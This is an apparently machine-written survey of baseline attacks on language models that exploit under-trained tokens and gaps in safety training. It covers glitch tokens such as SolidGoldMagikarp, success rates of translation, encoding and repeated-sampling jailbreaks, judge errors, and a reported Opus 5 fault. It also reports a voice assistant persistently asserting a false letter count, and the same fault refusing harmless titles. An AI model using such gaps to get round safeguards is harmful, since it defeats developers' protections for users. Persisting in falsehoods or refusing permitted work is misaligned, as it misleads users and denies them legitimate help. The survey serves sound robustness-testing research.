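# Baseline attacks on under-trained and under-optimised parts of language models, and their lessons for robustness testing

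## Tokens, training gaps and baseline attacks

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every unit of text that could come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and to refuse requests that would help someone do harm. Both kinds of training leave gaps. Some units in the model's vocabulary almost never occur in the text it learned from. Some ways of expressing a request rarely appear in the examples from which it learned to refuse, though the model can process them well enough. Simple attacks can exploit either gap without any optimisation against the model. They are useful in red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults before someone else does) mainly as a minimum test, because a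 defence that fails against them is unlikely to hold against an attacker with time and money.

### How text becomes tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are often fragments of words. A separate program, the tokeniser, splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build that vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, originally a data-compression technique. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split words for machine translation. The procedure starts with single characters, counts how often each pair of neighbours occurs in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new vocabulary entry, and repeats until it reaches the number of merges the developer chose.

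Their toy corpus, which is small enough to work through by hand, contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. Before any merges, "e" is followed by "s" nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest", and no other pair is more frequent. The merges below omit the marker that Sennrich and colleagues put at the end of each word, and ties go to the pair counted first.

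| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences | "newest" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | n e w es t |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | n e w est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | n e w est |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | n e w est |
| 5 | n + e | 6 | ne w est |
| 6 | ne + w | 6 | new est |
| 7 | new + est | 6 | newest |

The method was designed to handle words that the corpus did not contain, and the same merges, applied in the same order, turn "lowest" into "low" and "est". After the seventh merge, however, four of the seven new entries no longer occur in the corpus as separate tokens, though the vocabulary keeps them. Every "ne" and "new" has become part of "newest", every "es" part of "est", and every "lo" part of "low". Sennrich and colleagues mentioned a real case in a footnote, where every occurrence of "safeguar" in their training text had become part of "safeguard". They met no such symbol in testing and thought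 the problem easy to fix.

### Why an entry can exist without being learned

The model uses each token's vocabulary number to look up an embedding, a vector of learned numbers that represents the token in all further computation. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the process with the sentence "Jack is a boy, Jane is a". The tokeniser splits the sentence into tokens, and the model looks up a vector for each one, computes probabilities for the next token, and predicts "girl".

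Before training, the embeddings hold arbitrary values. As the model predicts each next token in real text, training adjusts its weights (all its adjustable numbers, including the embeddings) to make the token that actually followed more probable. Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp* that, in models with separate vectors for reading and producing tokens, a training step changes a token's input embedding only if the token occurs in that step's text, apart from a general shrinking of the weights that some developers apply. If a token never occurs, its input embedding therefore keeps its starting value or, with this shrinking, drifts towards zero, however long training lasts.

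How does such a token get into the vocabulary at all? The corpus for byte-pair encoding may be the model's own training set or some other large collection of text, as *What changes when you randomly choose BPE merge operations?* (2023) notes, and in practice developers often use a smaller one. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, reduce the matter to a threshold:

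$$t \in V \iff \mathrm{freq}_C(t) \ge \theta$$

A string enters the vocabulary if it is frequent enough in the tokeniser's corpus, and the size of the vocabulary sets the threshold. This is an idealisation, since each merge changes the counts for the next. The condition does not depend on the model's training text. A username repeated thousands of times on one website can therefore clear the threshold, and if the developers then leave that website out of the training text, the username stays in the vocabulary but the model has no examples from which to learn what it stands for.

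Land and Bartolo's counts fit this account. They tested the roughly 2% of each vocabulary that looked least trained, and confirmed an entry as under-trained if the model gave it less than a 1% chance even when prompted to repeat it. They confirmed 49 and 67 entries in two sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Phi-2 and GPT-J, later models by other developers, reuse GPT-2's tokeniser with different training text, and had 103 and 200 confirmed entries. GPT-NeoX, whose tokeniser and model were trained on the same dataset, had 10. OLMo, which uses GPT-NeoX's tokeniser but different training data, had 178, and is perhaps the strongest evidence. These models also differ in other ways, so the comparison makes the mismatch a likely cause but does not isolate its effect. Matching the two bodies of text does not remove the problem entirely, because merge leftovers remain, such as the fragment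 "FFIRMED", one of GPT-NeoX's ten.

### Stages of training and three kinds of gap

The training described so far is pre-training, in which the model learns language and much about the world from a large dataset. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) lists two further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of prompts with suitable responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers adjust it towards responses that people prefer. "Post-training" covers everything after pre-training, and safety training is the part that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Post-training uses far fewer examples than pre-training, so a model may know how to do something without having learned when not to do it.

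Gaps can therefore open in more than one place. The "TheNitrome" case that Li and colleagues report shows what happens when a model meets a token it has hardly seen. When a user asked text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, about the game studio Nitrome, the tokeniser split the name into two ordinary tokens, "Nit" and "rome", and the model answered properly. With one space deleted, the tokeniser produced the single entry "TheNitrome", and the model began to talk about curry dishes. (The more famous SolidGoldMagikarp is an entry of the same sort.)

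Common tokens can also reach a model in an unfamiliar arrangement or format. A tokenizer normally splits "lowest" into "low" and "est", but six single-letter tokens can also spell the word. In a real model, each of those letters is a common token, but the six rarely appear in sequence in place of the usual two fragments. Similarly, a soup recipe in Morse code uses familiar dots and dashes in an order that rarely appeared in training.

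The remaining gap involves inputs that the model handles well but has not learned to refuse. Suppose a company trains an assistant to decline questions about football, using only English examples. The model's pre-training data included plenty of Welsh. Someone who asks in Welsh for the offside rule may well get a clear explanation, because the refusal did not carry over to Welsh.

"Under-trained" fits rare tokens, because training barely updated their embeddings. "Under-optimised" is a better term for unfamiliar arrangements and for requests outside the reach of safety training. The model can process these inputs, but later training did little to shape how it responds to them. These two cases overlap, since a request in an odd format may also be one that safety training missed. Verma and colleagues use a single term, mismatched generalisation, for inputs that safety training did not adequately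 cover, and their examples include encoded text.

The literature often blurs these distinctions, most of all in its use of the term "glitch token". Land and Bartolo define it by cause, as an entry nearly or entirely absent from training. Li and colleagues define it by behaviour, as a token that the model fails to repeat, to spell out or to give the length of. They found 7,895 such tokens among the 182,517 entries of three vocabularies, about 4%, whereas Land and Bartolo's confirmed tokens typically make up 0.1 to 1% of a vocabulary. The definitions may not explain the whole difference, because the models and tests also differed. But a model may easily miscount the letters of a token that appeared many thousands of times in its training data, so the behavioural definition can include well-trained tokens. Verma and colleagues blur another distinction by listing anomalous tokens among jailbreaks,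 which are ways round a model's safety training, although a malfunction such as a digression on curry is not a harmful answer.

### Baseline attacks and the access they need

A baseline attack takes little compute and follows a fixed rule or varies the request at random, without optimisation against the target. Examples include translating every test request into another language and sending the unaltered request fifty times. In an adaptive attack, someone designs or adjusts the attack against the particular model or defence under test. Gradient-based attacks are a compute-intensive kind of optimisation that uses the model's weights to calculate which changes to the input would make a compliant answer more probable. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) allowed the best-known gradient-based attack 250 optimisation steps with batches of 512 candidates.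 In the same comparison, an attack that wraps the request in a fixed fictional frame took one response per request.

Most baseline attacks require only sending text and reading the reply. Others need token probabilities, which some programming interfaces return directly and others reveal indirectly through their settings. Methods that use gradients need the model's weights, so the attacker must be an insider or the model must be open for download. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack black-box if the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system beyond the ability to query it, white-box if the attacker has complete knowledge, and grey-box if the attacker's knowledge is in between. Finding an attack can require different access from using it. Land and Bartolo need the weights to search a vocabulary for under-trained tokens, but anyone can then type the tokens they find.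 Feeding a model "lowest" as six separate letters is hard through an ordinary text box, because the tokeniser determines how the word is split.

NIST classes adaptive attacks as white-box because the attacker takes the defence into account, but attackers can also adapt without inside access. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the adaptive attackers saw only the outcomes of their attempts and revised their text accordingly. Against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. (Prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, so these figures do not transfer directly to refusals.) Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences with strong adaptive attacks and found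 none of them robust. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that adaptive attacks were still much more effective than static ones against recent models, and that the attacks that still worked relied on framing rather than encoding. Good results against baseline attacks are therefore necessary for a claim of robustness, but far from sufficient.

### What an attack success rate measures

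Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name misleads, because the rate counts goals achieved and not attacks that worked. With *n* requests and up to *K* tries at each, Nguyen and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

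Here $q_i$ is a request, $y_{it}$ is the model's answer on try $t$, and $J$ is the judge (a person, a model or a simple rule), which returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. A request counts if at least one of $K$ tries produces a harmful answer.

An attack's chance of success depends heavily on the number of tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$, so a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries. Models with the same average success rate on a single try can also differ over many tries. Suppose one model answers every harmful request 1% of the time, while another always answers one request in a hundred and never answers the rest. Both score 1% on one try, but with 90 tries per request the first model's score rises to about 60% and the second's stays at 1%.

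This makes plain repetition a serious baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat fifty times each, with output randomness set high, and reached a success rate of 0.83. An earlier study had reported 0.88 for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, though with a different judge. The 0.83 is weaker evidence of danger than it seems, since many requests in the test set are harmless, such as one for tips on dating apps. But the result does show that an elaborate attack given fifty tries has to beat fifty plain tries before its success can be credited to its design.

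The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tried requests in four less widely used languages on three open models. The success rate was 96.0% under a keyword judge, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% under a language model given written scoring instructions. For one of the models, they read the final answers and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English. They rightly say that disagreement alone does not show which judge is wrong, but those translations make the higher figure hard to defend.

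Errors of this kind have a simple arithmetic. If α is the true single-try success rate, the judge will on average report

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers it catches and FPR the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, a true rate of 2% turns into a reported rate of nearly 12%. Repetition makes this worse. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a hundred will, over 100 independent tries, report success on about 63% of requests even if the model never complied.

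*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges' verdicts on answers from attack experiments with 6,642 human labels and found that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The human raters saw only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the finding applies to doubtful cases and not to the plain refusals that most judges recognise.

### Kinds of evidence

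Evidence about training gaps comes from several kinds of work, and they do not answer the same question.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| User reports | Does the odd behaviour occur in a deployed system at all? |
| Analysis of weights | Which vocabulary entries did training hardly touch? |
| Vocabulary-wide tests | Which entries does the model mishandle, whatever the cause? |
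| Controlled changes of tokenisation | Does behaviour change when the text stays the same and only the tokens differ? |
| Attack experiments | Does a class of input draw harmful answers that the plain request does not? |
| Repeated sampling | How quickly do rare failures add up over many tries? |
| Benchmark studies | How much of a reported rate comes from the tries, the judge and the test set? |

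## What users of deployed models have reported

The simplest evidence of a training gap comes from people who type something unusual into a deployed model and publish the reply. Two such cases have enough detail to examine closely. One is the discovery of SolidGoldMagikarp and similar tokens in early 2023. The other is a fault that users found in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, where the model sometimes continued a message as if it were an unfinished document.

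### The discovery of SolidGoldMagikarp

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe how they came across these tokens while developing a method for finding prompts that lead a model to a chosen output. As part of that work, they clustered the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, and many clusters grouped related words. To see what a cluster was about, they looked up the token nearest its centre. Over many runs the same few strings came up, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", none of which had any visible connection with the words around them.

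Rumbelow and Watkins first guessed that the strange tokens had the embeddings closest to zero, but this was wrong. In GPT-J, the tokens lay close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. Their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), reports the same for the smallest GPT-2 model but the reverse for the largest, where the tokens tended to lie as far from the average as possible. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that training had hardly moved these embeddings from their starting values, which differed between models. This was only a guess at the time, but it fits what is now known about how training changes embeddings.

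Rumbelow and Watkins found little about the strings in a web search, so they asked ChatGPT to repeat them. It returned "distribute" for "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" for "TheNitromeFan". They couldn't control ChatGPT's randomness, and OpenAI kept changing the chatbot, so they moved to an older GPT-3 model, davinci-instruct-beta, with randomness set to zero. They used twelve slightly different wordings to ask for each string. The model replied that it could not hear, spelled out unrelated words or gave some other token, and for "StreamerBot" it produced "You're a jerk." The same request often produced a different reply the next time, which should not happen at that setting. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that tiny rounding errors affected which continuation the model produced when the probabilities were almost equal. One commenter replied that OpenAI's models also varied like this on ordinary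 prompts.

Rumbelow and Watkins then put the whole vocabulary through the same test. They used automatic matching to remove the tokens that the model repeated correctly, then gave ChatGPT the remaining few thousand to copy in lists of fifty. This left 374 tokens, of which they judged about 133 "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused", though they admit that the boundary is fuzzy. One confused token, "bsite", came back as "website" and looks like a leftover from the tokenizer's merges.

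Rumbelow and Watkins's follow-up includes a less striking test that provides better evidence. They showed three open models a few examples of copying, then gave them a string to copy.

| Model | 85 anomalous tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT2-xl | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The models could copy nearly all of the nonsense strings, even though they had presumably never seen those either, because a random string breaks up into common tokens. The difficulty therefore comes from the token, not the novelty of the text. The failure is only partial, since the largest GPT-2 repeated about half of the supposedly unspeakable tokens.

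The insults are much weaker evidence of what a typical user would have seen. A commenter who tried to reproduce the results got the wrong words and the broken-off answers, but none of the insults or ominous remarks, and asked which model had produced them. Rumbelow and Watkins had collected many thousands of completions by prompting with 133 tokens in twelve wordings, often several times each. They estimate that about 15% contained "newcom", an ordinary fragment of "newcomer". They give no such figure for the insults, which are the most memorable completions from a very large set.

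Some Twitter users knew about the SolidGoldMagikarp token before the first of the LessWrong posts, which the forum's index page, *Glitch Tokens*, dates to 5 February 2023. Three days earlier, in the Twitter thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), one participant had suggested asking GPT-3 to repeat the token as an exercise. Another was using the replies to tell models apart, since ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably gave "distribute" where text-davinci-002 gave "disperse".

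### Where the strings came from

Readers did much of the tracing. In the comments under the first post, they recognised several of the strings as usernames from r/counting, a section of Reddit whose members count upwards by posting consecutive numbers. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times, and SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan, Smartstocks and Adinida all appeared on the leaderboard. The creator of TPPStreamerBot, another of the tokens, commented that it was a program that reposted a video streamer's chat messages to Reddit.

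*SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023), a third post from the same project, traced other strings to their sources. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" and "quickShip" came from the page source of online shops. Ten tokens came from the game Kerbal Space Program, others came from Minecraft logs, and a group including "Dragonbound" and "Leilan" came from Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game. Searches found no source for a few strings, including a row of question marks and hyphens that had prompted one of the insults.

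These origins explain how the strings became frequent enough to enter the vocabulary, but not whether they were missing from the model's training data. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* offers some evidence on this by counting tokens in OpenWebText, a public re-creation of GPT-2's training data. The count is zero for both "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan". The order of the vocabulary offers similar evidence. Byte-pair encoding numbers entries in the order it creates them, and "TheNitrome" is number 42,089 while "TheNitromeFan" is 42,090. The shorter string was probably little more than a step towards the longer one, as "ne" was towards "newest".

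GPT-3 had evidently learned something about some glitch tokens, even ones it could not repeat reliably. "petertodd", the handle of a Bitcoin developer, has a count of 29 in the same list, and the third post reports that GPT-3's completions for it often mentioned cryptocurrency. One commenter also found that ChatGPT sometimes treated the r/counting usernames as numbers, which is hard to explain if they never appeared in context in its training data. A count of zero in OpenWebText does not rule this out, because OpenWebText only approximates the data behind GPT-2, and ChatGPT was a later model with its own training data.

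### Unfinished documents in Claude Opus 5

On 27 July 2026, users of the social network X reported that some messages containing a dividing line made the newly released Opus 5 reply as if the user had not finished writing. Some replies began in the middle of a clause. The fault had no obvious connection to rare tokens. The next day, the blog Austin's Nerdy Things (2026) published a study titled *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*. In the study, a message consisting only of a dividing line produced a short story of 10,601 characters.

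The study used 649 calls through Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, and 720 through Anthropic's own API. Opus 5 itself ran the probes and drafted the analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reviewed the findings and rejected two of them. The author says he mostly directed the work and paid for it. No independent person appears to have reviewed the work before publication, but the author published the scripts and raw responses, so others can check the counts.

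A 72-call comparison tested different inputs, each sent without other text. A heading marker in markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, produced 1,849 output tokens on average, and a standard markdown dividing line produced 1,326. The HTML code for the same line did not trigger long outputs, nor did one or two hyphens. A plain "hi" produced 34 tokens. The author concluded that markdown grammar is the trigger, because the model receives a valid piece of a document without the rest of it.

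That rule does not fit all the data. The markdown signs that open a quotation and a numbered list are also valid, but they did not trigger the fault. A row of equals signs did, even though it is ordinary text on its own. The averages are also unreliable, because the comparison lists fifteen inputs, which works out to about five calls each, and in a separate test ten identical calls produced anything from 17 to 4,867 tokens. One long story can therefore determine whether an input looks like a trigger. The large differences are probably real, but the weakest trigger averaged 254 tokens and the highest non-trigger 223, which is too close to mark a clear boundary.

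The work on explanations is stronger. Some replies began mid-word, so hidden formatting text from the service might have leaked into the output. To test this, the author sent the opening of a document header that stopped after an ordinary word, and the replies extended that word into a longer one. A leaked template could not depend on the last word the user typed, so this explanation failed. When the author cut off a plain sentence mid-word, the model remarked in all 12 runs that the message seemed incomplete, but it continued the text when the same kind of cut came inside a document header.

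Many of Opus 5's stories were about mapmakers and missing places, which the model attributed to the habits of literary fiction. The author tested this theory by varying the genre and profession in an unfinished title, and the results did not support it either. The model mentioned something missing in only 2 of 12 titles about blacksmiths, even when they were framed as short stories, but it kept doing so for cartographers when the title was framed as a survey log. The profession therefore seemed to matter more than the genre. The author also withdrew explanations based on caching and escalation, and two further claims that the model had made about itself.

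A different failure occurred in a run with reasoning mode off, where the model wrote out its deliberations in the visible reply. It had drafted a suitable two-sentence answer by character 1,488, but then looped, writing "Done." on 27 lines and "Final." on 23, and gave the drafted answer only about 4,000 characters later. This single output shows only that such a loop can happen.

The most practical result concerns the system prompt, the instructions that a company using the model puts before the user's message. These figures are for a bare dividing line on Anthropic's own interface.

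| Setting | Replies that were documents |
|---|---|
| No system prompt | 7 to 10 of 12 |
| No system prompt, reasoning on | 10 of 12 |
| Prompt that only calls the model a helpful assistant, reasoning off | 9 of 12 |
| The same short prompt, reasoning on | 1 of 12 |
| Prompt that describes a conversation with a user | 0 of 24 |

The difference between the first row and the last is too large to put down to chance, but it does not prove that the prompt removes the fault, since a true rate of 12% would still give no documents in 24 runs about one time in twenty. The author went too far in telling readers that their chatbots were fine, because other users were seeing similar behaviour in Anthropic's own chat application after typing a phrase that announced further text and stopping after a dash. *What Claude Saw Below* (Nicholls, 2026), a psychologist's essay, describes several hundred such replies,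 most of them produced in an ordinary account. The system prompt may well have disabled one trigger but not another.

In post-training, a model learns to treat one block of text as the user's message and the next as its own reply. Nicholls and the original poster in the forum thread *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) both think that the unfinished input made Opus 5 continue the text, as it would have done before that training. Both also found that, in reply to a follow-up question, the model attributed its own strange text to the user, as one would expect if it had failed to identify where the user's message ended. If they are right, such inputs fall in an under-optimised region. Headings and dividing lines are common in training text, but messages that contain nothing else are probably rare in the examples from which a model learns to converse. Outsiders cannot check this against the training data.

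Some users suspected that the model was showing them other people's private prompts. The original poster considered this explanation but dropped it. Nicholls could not disprove it but thought it extremely unlikely, because the supposed users' messages contained phrases Claude often uses and the replies drew on details from Nicholls's own saved memory. A model trained on many user messages can also invent new ones. These are good reasons to doubt a leak, but only Anthropic's records could rule one out completely.

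### Whether the fault weakened safeguards

The blog's author says the fault is not a jailbreak and cites two outputs as evidence. In one, the model spontaneously wrote a long dialogue arguing that removing a model's constraints does not liberate it. In the other, it rejected an inserted instruction to adopt a persona with a hidden "shadow self". Neither probe asked for anything dangerous, so these outputs don't show whether the model would have refused a dangerous request.

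In the same study, 10.7% of the 720 calls to Anthropic's interface ended in a formal refusal, nearly all of them on unfinished documents. The model refused one harmless title for a maintenance log in all 12 runs, but in none of 12 runs without the title's number. Some kind of safety mechanism was clearly still active, but it may have been reacting to the wrong features, and its refusals of harmless text are weak evidence of how it would treat a harmful request in the same form.

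A commenter in the forum thread disagrees and says that people can use the fault to make the model violate its guardrails. The comment doesn't include an example, the number of attempts or a description of what the model did, so it is little more than a reason to run a test.

Nicholls takes a position between the two. In some replies, Claude invented users who tried to talk it out of its rules, and whenever it then spoke as itself, it did not give in. But Nicholls disagrees with the blog's view that the safety layer was intact, because the model also produced manic monologues in Nicholls's own voice and an invented account of an overdose. Such material could harm a vulnerable reader even though it does not answer a harmful request.

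Part of the dispute is therefore about what a safeguard is for. An attack success rate would miss most of these outputs, because nobody had made a harmful request. Whether the fault makes refusals less likely is not hard to test. Someone would have to send the same harmful requests both plainly and as unfinished documents, with equal numbers of tries and the same judge. None of these sources reports such a comparison, and until someone makes it, neither the confident denial nor the confident warning deserves much weight.

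### Selection, replication and silent changes

A published transcript, if genuine, can prove that a fault exists but not that it is common. The person who started the Opus 5 thread says the linked outputs were the most striking ones, not a representative sample. Another participant found that nearly all outputs concerned mental illness, sycophancy or other safety matters, but had almost always asked for a transcript, which may have steered the results. Even the blog's careful counts are rates for inputs that the author chose because they caused trouble. It is unknown how often ordinary users send such messages, so nobody outside Anthropic can say how many conversations were affected.

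Users who tried to replicate the fault got very different results. One forum user reported success about 70% of the time after correcting the type of dash. Another failed in more than 30 tries in the chat application, then succeeded through the programming interface. At a 70% success rate, 30 failures in a row would practically never happen by chance, so the two must in effect have been testing different systems. A third user compared accounts on the same subscription tier and concluded that some could not show the fault at all, perhaps because the company routed their messages differently.

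By early August some users believed that Anthropic had fixed the problem. Nicholls had no public comment from the company to confirm this, but could no longer trigger the problem reliably in Opus 5 after 2 August. It still occurred in the older Opus 4.8. A fix is the most likely explanation, but a change in routing or settings would look the same to users. Something similar happened in 2023. Rumbelow and Watkins saw ChatGPT's answer for "Smartstocks" change from "Followers" to "406" within a couple of weeks, and then to an answer that stopped after the opening quotation mark. By 14 February, nine days after their first post, ChatGPT appeared to be patched. Anyone who first tried the tokens in ChatGPT that week could have wrongly concluded that the report was false. The report can still be checked on the open GPT-2 and GPT-J models, because their weights do not change, but outsiders have no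 fixed copy of Opus 5 to test.

Users may also blame the wrong model. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a viral clip from September 2026 in which ChatGPT's voice mode said that "seventeen" contains three e's and repeated the claim each time the user corrected it. The assistant had said it was running on GPT-6. Landymore reports a reply from an OpenAI employee, who said the voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass difficult questions to a stronger model but had not done so. The clip is therefore sound evidence of a fault in the product but not evidence about GPT-6, and a model's statement about its own identity is an unreliable way to identify which model produced a test result.

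Developers can measure habits that users report only as anecdotes. In April 2026, users noticed that GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. The Indian Express (2026), in *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem*, reports that OpenAI had measured a 175% rise in "goblin" and a 52% rise in "gremlin" in ChatGPT's replies after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors about creatures. Shrivastava, in *OpenAI fixes ChatGPT bug that made it overuse goblin and gremlin metaphors*, reports that OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added instructions to restrain it. Users noticed the habit on their own, but explaining it took usage counts and reward signals that only OpenAI had.

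## Finding under-trained tokens from weights and from behaviour

Rumbelow and Watkins came across SolidGoldMagikarp by accident, then sorted a few thousand doubtful tokens from a single vocabulary. Later researchers wanted a search that would work on any model. Some look in the weights for embeddings that training hardly changed. Others give the model an easy task for every token, such as repeating it, and record the failures. Land and Bartolo, who start from the weights, typically confirm 0.1 to 1% of a vocabulary as under-trained. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the behaviour of ten models and classed 11.86 to 19.50% of the entries as glitch tokens. Both ranges can be right, because the first counts under-trained tokens and the second counts tokens that the models mishandled.

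### The trace that disuse leaves in the weights

A model has an output embedding for every entry in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, it computes a vector $h$ from the text so far and multiplies it with each output embedding. The larger the product, the higher the probability $p_i$ of token $i$. After each prediction, plain gradient training changes the output embedding $E_i$ by

$$\Delta E_i = \begin{cases} +\eta\,(1-p_i)\,h & \text{if token } i \text{ came next} \\ -\eta\,p_i\,h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

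where $\eta$ is a small step size. The correct token moves towards $h$, and all the others move slightly away from it.

An ordinary token is pushed both toward and away from $h$, but an unused token is only ever pushed away. All unused tokens are pushed away from the same vectors at the same moments, so over many predictions they drift in a common direction, roughly opposite to the average $h$. Land and Bartolo suggest, as a working hypothesis, that this also helps the model, because a single shared direction is enough to give a very low score to every token that is never correct.

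An unused input embedding, by contrast, either keeps its initial length, which is usually small, or shrinks under weight decay, so a short input embedding is a sign of disuse. If weight decay takes one part in 100,000 off a vector at every step, the input embedding of a token that never occurred has less than 1% of its original length after 500,000 steps.

Some models have tied embeddings, meaning they use the same matrix for input and output. Gradients from the output side then change every token's vector at every training step, so an unused token's vector doesn't stay short, and its direction becomes a better sign of under-training than its length.

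### Two indicators

To measure direction, Land and Bartolo need some tokens that they know the model never saw. These can be placeholders that the developers reserved for later use, spare rows beyond the end of the vocabulary, or byte values that never occur in valid text. They average the output embeddings of these reference tokens, written here as $r_1$ to $r_m$,

$$\bar{r} = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_m}{m}$$

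and compute the cosine distance from this mean unused vector to the output embedding of every token:

$$C_i = 1 - \frac{\bar{r}\cdot E_i}{\lVert \bar{r}\rVert\,\lVert E_i\rVert}$$

The distance is 0 for a vector that points in exactly the reference direction and 1 for a vector at right angles to it. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but this example uses two. Suppose the reference, the mean unused vector, is (1, 0). For a token at (0.9, 0.1), the dot product with the reference is 0.9 and the token's length is √0.82, about 0.906, so the distance is 1 − 0.9/0.906, or 0.006. For a token at (0.2, 0.8), the dot product is 0.2, the length is about 0.825 and the distance is 0.757. Only the first token looks unused. The distance does not depend on the vector's length, so a token at (0.09, 0.01) also has a distance of 0.006.

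Rumbelow and Watkins had used distance from the average of all embeddings, but this measure gave opposite results for two sizes of GPT-2. Measuring distance from known unused tokens avoids that problem but requires choosing a reference set. The second indicator, the length of the input embedding, needs no reference set, and Land and Bartolo use it for every model whose embeddings are not tied.

Using either indicator requires some knowledge of how the developers trained the model. The code behind GPT-NeoX applies weight decay only to the vectors in use, so its unused embeddings stay well above zero, although a low value is still a good predictor. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay on its embeddings, and only the output indicators worked. A marker that opens every text has an input embedding that looks trained but an output embedding that looks untrained, because the marker is in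 every input but is never a prediction target.

Land and Bartolo also tried correcting for a bias that all embeddings might share, such as by subtracting the overall mean first, but this gave no consistent improvement. For the smaller of two Gemma models from Google, the number of confirmed tokens ranged from 2,889 to 3,310 across four versions of the output indicator, so such counts are approximate.

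### Confirming a candidate by repetition

The indicators rank tokens but give no natural cut-off. Land and Bartolo take the 2% of the vocabulary that looks least trained and check whether the model can reproduce each token.

They first set aside the entries they cannot test fairly. Some are fragments of a multi-byte character, which do not form valid text on their own. Others are unreachable, meaning the tokeniser never produces them from any text. They find these by converting each entry to text and tokenising that text. If the result differs from the original entry, no user can enter that token by typing it.

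Three prompts then make it as easy as possible for the model to repeat the string. One shows a device that has already copied the string many times, another is a question about the string's meaning in a format where the answer begins with the string, and the last repeats the string several times in a row. The model generates three tokens after each prompt, with randomness off. Land and Bartolo confirm the target token as under-trained if its probability is below 1% at every generated position after all three prompts.

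This standard is so strict that a token that reaches 5% at best is not confirmed as under-trained, although a user who asked for it would see the wrong answer nearly every time. The test can also wrongly flag a well-trained token, for example if the model is so biased towards English that it translates a foreign word instead of copying it. Land and Bartolo accept both kinds of error, and say that in some cases the indicator predicts a token's behaviour better than the repetition test does.

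### The check against OLMo's training data

Few developers release the data needed to test whether a short or oddly placed embedding means that a token had little training. OLMo's developers did, so Land and Bartolo compared the indicators for version 1.7 with the number of times each token appeared in the first pass through the training data. All the indicators correlated strongly with the counts, and not only among the rarest tokens.

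They then gave the repetition test to all 49,575 testable tokens and confirmed 191. Of these, 175 were among the 993 candidates in the top 2%. More than one candidate in six was therefore under-trained by this standard, against about one in 3,000 of the remaining tokens, and the cut at 2% found 92% of the confirmed tokens with a fiftieth of the tests. (Land and Bartolo's main table gives 178 for the same model, because the number in the top 2% varies from 175 to 179 with the choice of indicator.)

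This is the best evidence that under-training can be detected from weights alone, though it comes from one model. More than 800 of the 993 candidates still passed the repetition test, so a model can evidently learn to copy a token it has rarely seen.

### How many there are and where they come from

The following counts from Land and Bartolo's survey add to those given earlier for GPT-2 and the models that share its tokeniser or OLMo's.

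| Model | Vocabulary | Candidates tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 49,152 | 968 | 128 | 0.26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
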